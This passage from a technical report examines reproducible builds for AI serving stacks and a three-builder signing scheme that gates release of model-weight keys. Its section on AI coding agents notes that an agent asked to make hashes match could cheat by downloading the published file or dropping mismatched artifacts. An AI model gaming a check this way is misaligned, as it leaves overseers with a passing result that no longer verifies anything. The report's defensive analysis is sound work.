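The closed libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN are among the most sensitive layers because they work directly on the weights. A company can record the hashes of NVIDIA's files and compare them with the hashes of other customers' copies. This would reveal a file altered for that company alone, but not a backdoor that NVIDIA's builder had put into every copy.

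Closed code also ends up inside programs whose own source is public. By default on Linux, nvcc copies NVIDIA's compiled runtime library into each program it builds. A rebuilder will get a matching file, but part of it comes from source the rebuilder has never seen.

A company can reduce its reliance on closed libraries by writing its own GPU code or using open collections such as NVIDIA's CUTLASS, which covers matrix multiplication. It then has to maintain more code, and may lose some speed where NVIDIA's closed libraries are better tuned.

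The open part of the driver is easier to rebuild because an ordinary C compiler can build it. Linux kernels often accept only signed components, so the Linux kernel's documentation describes a method like Bitcoin Core's, in which builders first make an unsigned build and then a second build that attaches the published signatures. If the kernel randomises the layout of its data, builders also need to share the random seed.

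### How CUDA code is compiled

A CUDA source file mixes ordinary C++ for the main processor with functions for the GPU. According to NVIDIA, nvcc compiles such a file in roughly these steps:

1. It separates the GPU functions from the ordinary code.
2. A proprietary compiler translates the GPU functions into PTX, a low-level language that is not tied to one GPU model.
3. A proprietary assembler, ptxas, turns the PTX into machine code for a particular model. It repeats this for each model the developer has listed.
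4. nvcc packs the machine code, usually with the PTX, into a single file called a fatbinary.
5. An ordinary C++ compiler such as GCC compiles the rest of the code with the fatbinary embedded in it.

When the program runs, NVIDIA's software picks the machine code that suits the GPU.

Outsiders can't run Wheeler's double-compiling test on nvcc, but they can replace part of nvcc with Clang, an open-source compiler that can also translate CUDA code into PTX. A company that did this would depend on NVIDIA only for ptxas and the closed libraries. PTX is text, so a reviewer could read the input to ptxas. Checking its output is harder because NVIDIA doesn't fully document the machine code of its GPUs.

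### Where nvcc puts random names

*Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows that a single constant in an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that keeps a name private to its file, can make nvcc's output vary between builds. The user compiled the same file twice with nvcc 12.6 and got two different hashes. Without the anonymous namespace, the hashes matched.

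The difference was in a name that nvcc had generated for the private constant. *Module ID & Registration*, an unofficial analysis by someone who took NVIDIA's compiled program apart, suggests where each part of such a name comes from:

| Part of the name | First build | Second build | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432e6cba | 432e6cba | Hash of the compiler options |
| 2 | 6_foo_cu | 6_foo_cu | Length of the file name, then the name |
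| 3 | a222da5b | a222da5b | Hash of details such as a file's date and the working directory |
| 4 | 37308 | 37378 | Process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program |

The process ID keeps names distinct when two copies of nvcc compile the same file at once. Without it, the names could clash when the linker joins the results. The third part could also vary between machines.

NVIDIA's documentation lists two options that help:

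```
nvcc -c src/foo.cu -o build/foo.o \
     --objdir-as-tempdir --frandom-seed=src/foo.cu
```

The first option puts temporary files in the same directory as the output, because nvcc otherwise embeds a temporary file name that changes each time. The second replaces the random numbers in generated names with a value based on the seed. NVIDIA says this second option can produce identical PTX and object files, and nvcc also passes the seed to GCC or Clang.

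Developers have to give each source file a different seed. The file's path within the project works well as the seed because it is unique to the file and the same on every machine. Nixpkgs, the package collection for Nix, sets a seed for ordinary C compilers, but it derives one seed per package, so applying its method to nvcc would give many files the same seed.

Some other nvcc settings can make builds differ between machines:

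- **GPU model.** With the setting "native", nvcc compiles for whatever GPUs it finds in the build machine. Builders should list the models by name.
- **Parallel compilation.** One option splits GPU code into pieces and compiles them at the same time. NVIDIA warns that its more aggressive form can affect the finished program's speed, so it evidently changes the code. Builders should agree on the number of pieces instead of letting each machine decide.
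- **Compression.** nvcc compresses the fatbinary by default, and the default method can change from one version to the next.
- **Tuning files.** An experimental option reads a file of optimisation settings for a particular workload. Builders need the same file.

They also need exactly the same version of nvcc, because NVIDIA may change the compiler's internal steps with any release. If a version still produces files that differ between builds, only NVIDIA can fix it. The forum user filed a bug report, but said about five of their other reports had gone more than two years without a reply.

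### What people have reproduced

No one appears to have published a bit-for-bit rebuild of a complete serving stack that uses CUDA. Existing results cover parts of such a stack, or versions of PyTorch that run without a GPU.

In September 2021, GNU (2021) reported that PyTorch was reproducible in its Guix package manager after developers moved PyTorch's bundled copy of NNPACK, a library of neural-network operations, into its own package. NNPACK itself was not reproducible, and the developers were looking for the cause in PeachPy, a tool that helps generate its machine code. Guix includes only free software, so its PyTorch did not use CUDA.

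Debian's build of pytorch-audio, a companion package to PyTorch that handles sound, stored the name of the build directory in the compiled library. Cascadian (2025) proposed a patch that passes just one extra option to the build tool, and expected it to make the package reproducible.

PyTorch can be hard to build at all. Debian's *Bug#1115701* (2025) reports that version 2.6.0 failed to compile when Debian rebuilt all its packages that September. PyTorch's code called a function in Gloo, a communication library, in a way that the installed version of Gloo did not accept. PyTorch's size is also a problem, and a Reproducible Builds test of an older version on 32-bit ARM processors ran out of time in February 2024.

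The builds in these cases differed for ordinary reasons, such as paths, generated code and changed libraries. There is no sign that PyTorch's CPU code is harder to make reproducible than other programs of its size. The GPU code could be harder, but nobody can tell until someone builds PyTorch with fixed seeds on several machines and publishes the hashes.

### Code that a running program generates

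Even a perfect match between shipped files leaves out code that the stack generates while it runs. This can happen in several ways:

- **The driver compiles PTX.** If a program has no machine code for the GPU it is running on, NVIDIA's software compiles the embedded PTX on the spot.
- **The program compiles CUDA source.** NVIDIA's *nvrtc* documents a library that lets a running program do this. With another library, described by NVIDIA, the program can pack the results into a fatbinary.
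- **Triton compiles Python.** Triton is a language for writing GPU code in Python. Its open-source compiler normally runs when a program first calls a function, and for NVIDIA's chips it relies on ptxas for the last step.
- **torch.compile writes new code.** This PyTorch feature examines a model as it runs, generates faster code for it, often in Triton, and compiles that. JAX similarly compiles a model's operations when the program first uses them.

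These tools usually cache their results on disk so that the program starts faster next time. Someone who could write to the cache might replace the saved machine code without touching any file that the rebuilders had checked, and the program would load the altered code the next time it started.

**Compiling ahead of time** is the most thorough remedy. The company lists the types of GPU it uses, compiles for each one during the build, and leaves out the PTX. PyTorch can also compile many machine-learning models in advance. Rebuilders can then compare hashes of the compiled files, as they would for any other artifact. But the company has to rebuild when it buys a new type of GPU, and each additional type makes the build longer and the files larger.

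**Pinning the cache** takes less work. The company runs the program once in a controlled environment, saves the generated code, and ships it as a read-only part of the program. Rebuilders repeat the run and compare caches. The caches may differ if the tool chose between versions of the code by timing them, since the fastest can vary. Developers can avoid this by timing the versions once and storing the choice in the source repository, where reviewers can see it and every later build will use it.

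**Forbidding generation** backs up the other two remedies. Removing nvcc and Triton from the servers is not enough, because the driver has its own PTX compiler. NVIDIA provides a setting that turns this compiler off. A program without suitable machine code will then fail to start, which is a useful test of whether the company has compiled everything in advance. The setting doesn't stop an intruder who already controls the program and can change its settings or load other machine code.

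These remedies may slow the model, because code generated at run time can suit the exact size of each request. The slowdown should be small if requests fall into a few known sizes that the company can compile for in advance. Researchers could lose more time, because they change their models several times a day and would have to wait for a new build each time.

### Python packages

Dietrich and White rebuilt Python packages without compiled parts, and fewer than one in five rebuilds matched the published package exactly. These packages should be the easiest layer to rebuild, since building one mostly means copying files into an archive. But every package contains a file that names the tool that made it, such as "setuptools (75.6.0)", and rebuilding with the next version of the tool changes that line. A second file lists the hashes of all the others, so it changes too.

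These differences are easy to remove in the packaging tools. A 2025 study by Benedetti and colleagues found that 12.2% of a sample of Python packages were reproducible. The rest failed mainly because their archives contained dates. Small changes to the tools raised the reproducible share to 98%, but they only compared their own builds with one another, which is easier than matching the published files.

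Dietrich and White's rebuilds also failed for other reasons:

| Cause | Share of the first tool's 3,343 failures | Share of the second tool's 4,541 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't identify the repository or revision | 41.9% | 21.1% |
| A tool or library needed for the build was unavailable | 18.9% | 7.3% |
| Looked for the project in the wrong directory | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Build finished but produced no package | 1.6% | 23.4% |
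| No suitable published package to compare with | Not applicable | 21.4% |

The study excluded 1,731 of its 12,180 releases, about 14%, because they had compiled parts and neither tool can rebuild such releases. PyTorch and most other packages that contain GPU code have compiled parts, so the study has no results for the layers where a backdoor could do the most harm.

Dietrich and White mention two attacks that show why AI companies should care about Python packages. In one, attackers exploited confusion between the public Python registry and PyTorch's own package index. In the other, attackers hijacked the automated build of ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner. An independent rebuild of ultralytics from its repository would probably have revealed the extra code.

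A company can protect its own serving stack by building each package from source with tools it has recorded, then asking its rebuilders to match those builds instead of the registry's files. The public packages' poor build records then matter much less, but the company has to build hundreds of packages and still has to find the right source for each.

### Huawei's experience with commercial systems

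*An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed account of reproducible builds at a large company. It describes work at Huawei, a telecommunications equipment maker that needed outside auditors to confirm that its products matched their source code. Thousands of developers worked on the systems and made hundreds of changes a day.

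Huawei first tried to repair each cause by hand, but this worked only for timestamps. Its engineers then wrote a tool that intercepts a build's requests to the operating system. When the compiler requests the time, for example, the tool returns a fixed value. One list specifies which programs get fixed values, and a second list names exceptions, because some builds break if the time never changes.

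Shi and colleagues built each system twice before and after using the tool:

| System | Identical files before | Identical files after | Different but explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, platform A | 32% | 100% (28 files) | 0 |
| First system, platform B | 0% | 100% (37 files) | 0 |
| Second system | 83% | 99.70% (2,253 files) | 6 |
| Third system | 88% | 99.99% (72,784 files) | 1 |
| CentOS 7.8, a Linux system | 85.87% | 94.56% (89,724 files) | 5,021 |

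The paper's summary says Huawei's systems were less than 50% reproducible before the work began, which is true only of the first. The other two were already mostly reproducible. For CentOS, small additions to the list accounted for another 91 files, and 52 remained unexplained.

Huawei counts a file as verified if auditors accept a written explanation of why it differs. Almost all the explained CentOS files were kernel drivers with digital signatures, for which the explanation is plausible. An accepted explanation is still weaker evidence than an exact match, and engineers may have to repeat the analysis for each build because the differences can appear in different places.

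Auditors from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain confirmed matches for eight product builds. But Shi and colleagues quote the auditors' complaint that matching builds remained "a bespoke project" and were not yet a consistent result of Huawei's normal process. By the time of the paper, 239 Huawei products used the method.

The method could suit a serving stack because it doesn't require changes to each library. It might even work on nvcc if the compiler is given a fixed process ID, although developers would have to check for clashing names. It doesn't help with closed components. When Huawei couldn't get the source of another company's software, it recorded the name and version, and an AI company can do little more with cuBLAS.

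Huawei gave its auditors a virtual machine with the tools already installed, which makes a match easier to obtain but the check less independent. An AI company that wanted independent rebuilders would have to let them assemble the build environment themselves, which takes more work.

### Engineering time

Shi and colleagues developed the method over several years but don't say how many hours the work took. They describe the effort as high at first and lower later, because specialists study each new cause of differences between builds once and other engineers then reuse the solution.

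The best comparison for a single large program is Mike Perry's two months on Firefox. PyTorch would probably take at least as long, because it also has GPU code and few people have worked on the problem. At a rough guess, a whole serving stack would take one engineer six months to two years, and would then need regular maintenance. The lower figure applies only if the company already builds its software from source with fixed versions. A company that installs whatever the public registry offers would have to change that first.

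Few companies seem to have made this investment. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined programs for trusted execution environments, where users have a particular reason to want reproducible builds, and could not reproduce 91.3% of them.

Experts also consider the work expensive. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) asked 17 of them to rate 33 protective measures from 1 to 5 for usefulness and cost. Their average ratings included:

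| Measure | Usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing proposed changes | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Reproducible builds | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Reviewing source code by hand | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Signing code | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Using a dedicated build service | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Using a fresh environment for each build | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Building libraries from source | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Ten of the 17 experts gave reproducible builds the highest mark for usefulness, and 12 rated the cost at 4 or 5. Developers in a separate survey put the cost lower, at 3.5. The experts thought a dedicated build service was less useful but cheaper, which fits the usual argument for starting with one. With only 17 experts, small differences between the averages mean little. Their ratings were also for open-source software in general, and they might have rated the cost higher for software that depends on a closed compiler.

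They also gave building libraries from source the worst ratio of usefulness to cost. One expert said that building from source only helps if someone reviews the code. But a company that wants its serving stack rebuilt will find this step hard to avoid, because rebuilders can't repeat a build that starts from somebody else's compiled files.

### Machine time and release delays

Computing costs much less. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on one Apple computer with 12 processor cores, or a little over three minutes for each of the 10,449 releases, including attempts with both tools. At that rate, a serving stack with 300 such packages would take about 17 hours. After that, the company would only need to rebuild packages that changed.

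PyTorch takes far longer to compile, mainly because nvcc has to produce separate machine code for each GPU model. If *n* builders each need *h* hours on a machine with *c* processor cores, and a core costs *p* dollars an hour, a release costs

*n* × *h* × *c* × *p*.

Suppose a build takes six hours on 64 cores, a deliberately high estimate, and a core costs five cents an hour. Three builders would use 3 × 6 × 64 = 1,152 core-hours, which would cost about $58. Doing this every night for a year would cost about $21,000, or about five weeks of an engineer's time at $240,000 a year.

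The estimate doesn't include GPUs, because nvcc can compile for a GPU that the machine doesn't have. Rebuilders would need GPUs if they had to repeat a run that generates code or times different versions of it.

A company that builds twenty times a day would pay about $420,000 a year at the same rate. It could cut this cost by rebuilding only the versions it plans to deploy. Each builder could also save compiled pieces and reuse them when the source hasn't changed. The builders shouldn't share these pieces, because one corrupted piece would reach every builder.

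The delay depends on when the builders start. Say the company's own builder takes six hours and two outside rebuilders take seven and ten. If they all start together, requiring all three builds adds four hours to the release, and requiring any two adds one. If the rebuilders start only after the company has finished, requiring all three adds ten hours.

These delays assume that the hashes match. A mismatch could add days while someone looks for the cause.

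### Repairs by AI coding agents

Since engineering time is the largest cost, AI agents that can do the repairs might change these estimates considerably. Several papers study agents that repair failed builds. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tests language models on packages that compile on one type of processor but fail on another. The model reads the error, edits the package and submits it again. *EvidenT* (2026) presents a system that repairs packages over repeated attempts, and *RELAY* (2026) combines agents with reusable rules to restore old builds.

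This work is relevant because many rebuilds fail before they produce anything to compare. An agent that could find or replace missing dependencies would save rebuilders a lot of time. But a repaired build that runs may still produce different bytes. No one appears to have published a figure for how often agents can make an unreproducible build match exactly.

Agents may well be good at making builds reproducible. Comparing two hashes shows immediately and definitively whether the builds match, diffoscope shows what still differs, and an agent can repeat the build all night without supervision. Most known causes of differences also have standard fixes that an agent could look up.

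An agent that only has to make the hashes match could also cheat. It might change the build to download the published file instead of compiling the source, or drop a mismatched file from the list of artifacts. Either change would produce a perfect score but make the check useless. So someone has to review the agent's changes, and the final test should run on a machine without access to the published files.

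### AMD's more open stack

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs for AI, publishes the source of most of its equivalent software, called ROCm:

| Layer | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| GPU compiler | Closed | Open, based on the LLVM compiler project |
| Matrix arithmetic | cuBLAS, closed | rocBLAS, open |
| Neural-network operations | cuDNN, closed | MIOpen, open |
| Communication between GPUs | NCCL, open | RCCL, open |
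| Driver inside the Linux kernel | Open | Open |
| Driver parts that programs load | Closed | Open |
| GPU firmware | Closed | Mostly closed |

The compiler makes the biggest difference. Rebuilders can compile AMD's compiler themselves, starting from different compilers, and apply Wheeler's test to the result. They can also read and rebuild the library that multiplies the weights. If someone finds a random name in the output, anyone can write a fix. Debian includes much of ROCm in its main section, so its rebuilders already check those packages, which they don't do for CUDA.

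Open source doesn't make a build reproducible, and no one appears to have published a bit-for-bit rebuild of a full serving stack for AMD's chips either. MIOpen can also compile GPU code while a program runs, so a company would still have to compile that code in advance or pin the cache. The firmware remains closed.

A company that already uses NVIDIA's chips would have to buy new hardware and adapt its own GPU code to move to AMD, which would cost far more than the rebuilds. ROCm's openness is more useful to a company that already runs models on both. That company could make the AMD version fully rebuildable down to the firmware, then apply what it learned about dates, paths and Python packages to the NVIDIA version, since those layers are largely the same.

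## Whether the single trusted builder can be removed for code that reads model weights

An AI company can stop depending on a single builder for its own code that handles unencrypted model weights. To do this, it has to make the code reproducible, have separate organisations build it, and withhold the key to the weights from any program for which their builds differ. On NVIDIA's chips, the company will still depend on NVIDIA's builders, because nobody else can rebuild the firmware and some of the libraries that handle the weights.

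### What the published security levels require

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for AI companies. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to keep out and the measures it would probably need.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it asks for in software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before adopting it |
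| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Follow the US standards institute's guide to secure development |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Have two people approve changes to sensitive code, and use as little outside code as possible near the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Meet SLSA Level 3 for all software, and let only prespecified, audited and signed code handle weights in a trusted execution environment |
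| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Build all software in-house or get it from an extremely reliable source |

None of the levels requires a second builder. A single well-protected build service can meet SLSA Level 3, which RAND calls "far from a guarantee". At SL3, a company keeps a read-only master copy of its security software and frequently compares the running copies with it. The comparison would reveal a program altered on a server, but not a backdoor inserted by the builder, because the master copy would contain it too.

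Another of RAND's requirements does point towards several builders. A company at SL4 should have four independent layers of defence, and one at SL5 should have eight, with each layer still holding if all the others fail. If one builder compiles the program that reads the weights, the service that hands out their key, and the software that monitors for theft, an intruder who controls that builder can defeat all three. They are therefore not independent in RAND's sense.

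Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) deals with the build more directly. Pattern Labs is a security company that works with AI developers, and the paper describes how to run a model in a trusted execution environment on somebody else's computers. It repeats RAND's rule that the code inside should be prespecified, audited and signed. It then considers three parties who may not trust one another: the model's owner, the cloud provider, and the user whose data the model processes. If any one of them controls the build, the others can't be sure that it hasn't added code to steal weights or data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest three remedies:

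- **Reproducible builds.** One party builds and publishes the program, and the others repeat the build and compare. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the container image and the final packaging for the trusted execution environment.
- **Binary analysis.** Experts use software tools to compare the compiled program with its source.
- **A ready-made program.** An outside organisation or open-source project supplies the program, along with evidence that somebody has checked it by one of the other methods.

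Binary analysis is weaker than a matching rebuild because a serious flaw can result from a single changed bit, as it did in OpenSSH. How much a ready-made program can be trusted depends on how well it was checked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend independent rebuilding as an option but don't require it.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also wrote a draft standard for RAND's highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. Their March 2026 draft puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights in an isolated network called a Weight Enclave. Only tested and signed programs may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Companies must also choose which sensitive operations need two people's approval, with particular attention to weights and their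 keys.

The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network link between facilities, so a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic. The same reasoning applies to builders, but Thiergart and colleagues don't extend the rule to them or mention independent rebuilding. They rely on the manufacturer's signature for AI chip firmware.

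The omission may reflect the draft's scope. It covers measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and its introduction says SL5 will need many others. But reproducible builds may belong among the slow measures too, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and making a whole serving stack reproducible could take longer. Advice on ordinary software already goes further. According to the security company ReversingLabs, an Enduring Security Framework guide to managing open-source software recommends both reproducible builds and binary analysis.

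### A release that needs three builders

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of the program that loads and runs its model. It has three builders: its own release team, an audit firm that rents machines from an unrelated cloud provider, and a government laboratory with its own hardware. None of them can log in to another's machines. A release could then go through these steps:

1. **Review.** Two engineers who didn't write the change approve one exact revision of the source, the build instructions, and a list of dependencies with their hashes.
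2. **Building.** Each builder compiles that revision and assembles the complete disk image, including the operating system. It then calculates the measurement *m* that a chip should report after loading the image.
3. **Signing.** Each builder signs *m* with its share of a signing key and publishes its result in a transparency log. A combining service joins the three partial signatures into one.
4. **Loading.** A server starts the image in a trusted execution environment. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, and the chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the temporary public key.
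5. **Releasing the weight key.** A key service checks the chip's report and the builders' joint signature. If both are valid, it encrypts the weight key so that only the program with the matching temporary private key can read it.

Loading and key release follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design. The joint signature adds the requirement that the builders agree.

The arithmetic of the signature can enforce that agreement. In one type of scheme, each builder chooses a secret number, *d*₁, *d*₂ or *d*₃. The full signing key *d* is their sum, which nobody ever calculates. Builder *i* computes H(*m*) to the power *d*ᵢ, where H(*m*) is a hash of the measurement in a form that suits this arithmetic. Multiplying the three results gives a valid signature:

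```
H(m)^d1 × H(m)^d2 × H(m)^d3 = H(m)^(d1 + d2 + d3) = H(m)^d
```

If the third builder obtains a different measurement *m*′, it contributes H(*m*′)^*d*₃ instead, and the product is not a valid signature on either measurement. The company therefore doesn't have to trust anyone to compare the results. When the builders set up the scheme, each has to prove that it knows its secret number. Otherwise, a dishonest builder could choose a public key that cancels out the others.

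Three ordinary signatures would also work if the key service checked each one. A joint signature is more convenient for equipment that can check only one signature before running a program.

The key service should also reject machines that aren't on the company's own list, as Arni advises for attested builds, and programs running in debug mode, which lets outsiders watch what a program does. It also has to reject versions that the company has withdrawn, even though all three builders would have signed them correctly when they were new. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could load an old program with a known flaw and use the flaw to steal the weights.

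Requiring all three builders makes sense here because nobody can recall stolen weights, whereas a blocked release usually keeps the previous version running longer. If the previous version has a dangerous flaw, the company can withdraw it and stop the service until the builders agree. A company unwilling to do that could split the signing key differently, so that any two builders can sign.

### Corrupting one builder, then two

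Suppose an intruder compromises the release team's build machine with a tool like the one used in the SolarWinds attack, and the finished image contains code that copies the weights. The release team's measurement is *m*′, while the audit firm and the laboratory both get *m*. The partial signatures don't combine, so the release stops, and the log shows whose result differed.

The intruder might start the altered image on a server without a signature. The chip would report *m*′, and the key service would not release the key because no joint signature covers that measurement. The altered program would then have only encrypted weights to steal. Signing the correct measurement and secretly sending servers the altered image would fail for the same reason, because the chip measures the image it loads.

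Suppose the intruder also controls the audit firm's builder and makes the same change there. Because the build is reproducible, both builders produce identical altered images. If signatures from any two builders are enough, these two create a valid joint signature, the key service releases the key, and the intruder gets the weights. The laboratory's result would still differ, but people might notice only after the theft. If all three builders must sign, the laboratory's different result prevents the key from being released.

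As a compromise, the company could accept two matching results only if the third builder has reported nothing for a day, and reject the build if any builder reports a mismatch. This would let the company cope with a broken machine, but an attacker who controlled two builders could take the third offline and wait out the day.

| What the attacker controls | If all three must sign | If any two can sign |
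|---|---|---|
| One builder | Can block releases | Can do neither |
| Two builders | Can block releases | Can block releases or get a bad program accepted |
| Three builders | Can get a bad program accepted | Can get a bad program accepted |
| The service that combines signatures | Can block releases | Can block releases |
| The key service | Can take the weight key | Can take the weight key |

### Corrupting the comparison or the key service

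With a joint signature, a corrupted combining service can withhold the signature but can't forge one. A simpler design would have one program compare the three hashes and then ask an ordinary signing server to sign. An intruder who controlled that program could report a match for any file and get it signed, whatever the three builders produced.

Corrupting the key service does more damage. An intruder who takes the weight key and a copy of the encrypted weights can decrypt them anywhere, without running any program that the builders checked. The cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone with a stolen administrator account could edit its access rules. A company can run the service on its own machine instead, but it then has to write software that securely stores keys and checks chips' reports. From SL4 upwards, RAND requires the key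 to be made and kept inside a trusted execution environment.

The company can also divide the weight key *K* into three parts:

*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂ ⊕ *K*₃,

where ⊕ combines the parts bit by bit. Anyone with only two parts learns nothing about *K*. Three key services, run by different teams, would each hold one part and check the chip's report for themselves. The program would receive all three parts and combine them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split secrets as one way to enforce approval by two people.

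The software that the key services run should also come from the same three builders. If only the release team compiled it, one corrupted builder could put a backdoor in every key service.

### What still depends on one party

| What remains | What could go wrong | How a company could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source reviewers | They approve a backdoor, and every builder reproduces it | Use reviewers from different teams and keep the program small |
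| NVIDIA's compiler | It adds the same code to every build | Replace the open part with Clang, or use AMD's chips |
| NVIDIA's closed libraries | They copy weights while multiplying them | Write GPU code in-house or use open collections |
| NVIDIA's signed firmware | It turns off the protection of GPU memory | Ask NVIDIA to use several builders |
| Attestation root, the chip maker's signing keys | Someone with the keys creates false reports about which program is running | Accept reports only from machines on the company's own list, over a separately authenticated connection |
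| Key service | It gives the key to an attacker | Divide the key among several services |
| Whoever sets the rules | They replace the builders' public key with their own | Require several people to approve changes, and log them |

NVIDIA's firmware is the hardest of these to handle. Thiergart and colleagues observe that firmware implements a chip's other protections, so an attacker who could modify it could disable memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data transfer. Requiring NVIDIA's signature blocks other people's firmware, but not a backdoor inserted by a corrupted NVIDIA builder.

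A large customer might persuade NVIDIA to have a second organisation repeat its firmware builds under a confidentiality agreement. The draft standard already calls for AI companies to write security features into their chip contracts and to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed. A requirement for repeated builds would be easy to add to those contracts. RAND asks for source-code audits of all hardware at SL4 and describes GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. A source audit alone would only partly close that gap, because a repeated build is needed to check that the signed firmware was built from the audited source.

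None of this protects copies of the weights that never pass through the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the weights normally exist in unencrypted form when training finishes, before anyone prepares them for the protected system. An intruder who can reach those copies does not need to corrupt a builder. RAND's and the task force's other measures, such as isolated networks, have to protect those copies.

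### Source code that outsiders may not see

AI companies keep much of their code private, so volunteers can't rebuild it as they do Bitcoin Core. A company's own teams, contractors or governments would have to do it instead.

**Separate internal teams** are the quickest option to set up, and nobody outside the company sees the code. They protect against intruders if they use different administrators, hardware and cloud accounts, because an intruder then has to break in more than once. But because the teams share an employer, a senior executive or a court order could compel all of them. Customers would also have to take the company's word that the builds matched, as SolarWinds' customers do now.

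**Auditors under contract** can work for someone else and run their own machines. But an ordinary security audit examines procedures, while a rebuilder checks the bytes of one particular program. Apple, for example, commissioned an independent examination of whether its controls over the system that sets up its AI servers worked throughout a given period. To take part in the three-builder design, an audit firm would have to build every release, perhaps several a week, and keep its machine available. It would also hold another copy of the private source, which thieves could target. An encrypted build inside a trusted execution environment, such as Kettle's, would reduce that risk.

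**Government laboratories** have staff with security clearances and experience of foreign intelligence services. Britain has tried something similar with a centre that checked Huawei's builds. Huawei paid for the centre, and a government-led board supervised it. For AI, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include software security, and repeating builds could be one of its tasks. Another RAND report studies how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and lists verification as one of the four foundations of such a system. Repeated builds suit verification well because they give a clear result that is hard for an inspector to dispute.

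Some companies would hesitate to give a government their source code, because it might find flaws there and use them for its own spying. In the three-builder design, a government laboratory can't add a backdoor by itself, since the other two builders would get a different result. But it could delay a release, and if all three builders are in the same country, that country's government might be able to compel them all.

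No organisation should control enough builders to approve a release alone. If the builders are two internal teams and an audit firm, and any two signatures are enough, the company can approve a release over the auditors' objection. The auditors could then only warn customers. Requiring all three signatures gives the auditors a veto.

The secrecy problem is smaller for some of the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the trusted execution environment be able to load many different models and contain no secrets, since anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. They suggest sharing its source code among the parties or publishing it. A company could then let any number of outsiders rebuild the program while keeping the weights and the model's design encrypted. The company would be less willing to publish the GPU code that makes its model faster than its competitors'.

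### Apple's published images and other companies' statements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices, already links attestation to public records. Before launch, Apple promised to publish every production software image so that researchers could inspect the programs and compare them with a transparency log. Under this promise, quoted by 9to5Mac, a user's device will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple also promised to include some of its startup software and firmware in readable form.

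These rules protect users' data, but the same mechanism could protect weights. The key service would take the place of the user's device and send the weight key only to programs in the log. A company with private code could log only the hashes, without publishing the images.

Apple's design used its own chips at first. In June 2026, Stan reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri would use a custom version of Google's Gemini model and run on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple explains in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system now extends to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple requires its transparency rules to cover every component there, from firmware to application code.

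Publishing an image shows which program is running, but not which source code it was built from. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that without a reproducible build, no outsider can confirm that any source Apple publishes is what its servers run. According to the post, the security firm Trail of Bits reported the same gap in 2025 in the system that Meta's WhatsApp uses for private AI processing.

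The objection is correct, but its wording is too harsh. Publishing compiled programs makes it hard to give one user a special version, and it lets researchers look for backdoors even without the source. A reproducible build would make this easier, because researchers could read the source and know that it matched the compiled program.

A matching build wouldn't have removed the flaw that Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. A Sentry researcher found that Private Cloud Compute's code was vulnerable to path traversal, an attack that makes a program use files outside its permitted folder. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

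Other companies' public statements mostly concern who may approve or run a program. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that access to its model weights required two people's authorisation and that it controlled which programs could run on employees' devices. Google has described how it builds programs with one protected build service and admits them to its data centres. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs gives design advice but doesn't describe how Anthropic builds its own software. The SL5 draft thanks security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but says they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. None of these statements describes using outside builders for code that reads model weights.

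### Confining the rule to a small loading program

Making an entire serving stack reproducible takes a lot of work, so a company might apply the three-builder rule only to a small program that receives the key, decrypts the weights and passes them on.

The loader is a good place to start because reviewers could read all of its few thousand lines, and it wouldn't need PyTorch or any GPU code of its own. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms could pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other software. The loader would also change less often than the rest of the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed program of this kind could serve a wide range of models without frequent updates. With so few releases, even slow outside builders could keep up. Those builders could also compile the loader with tools built from a tiny seed, which would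 be impractical for code that needs NVIDIA's compiler.

The loader passes decrypted weights to another program, which can copy them. If only one builder compiles the program that runs the model, an intruder will corrupt that builder instead of the loader. The loader therefore has to check everything it starts. It could contain the builders' public key and pass weights only to files with their joint signature, but the company would then again have to rebuild the whole stack.

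The loader also has to treat the model strictly as data. Some file formats for models, including Python's widely used pickle format, allow a file to contain instructions that run when a program opens it. An attacker who altered such a file could run code inside the program that reads the weights without changing any build. A format that holds only numbers and their labels avoids this.

### Whether GPU libraries can stay outside

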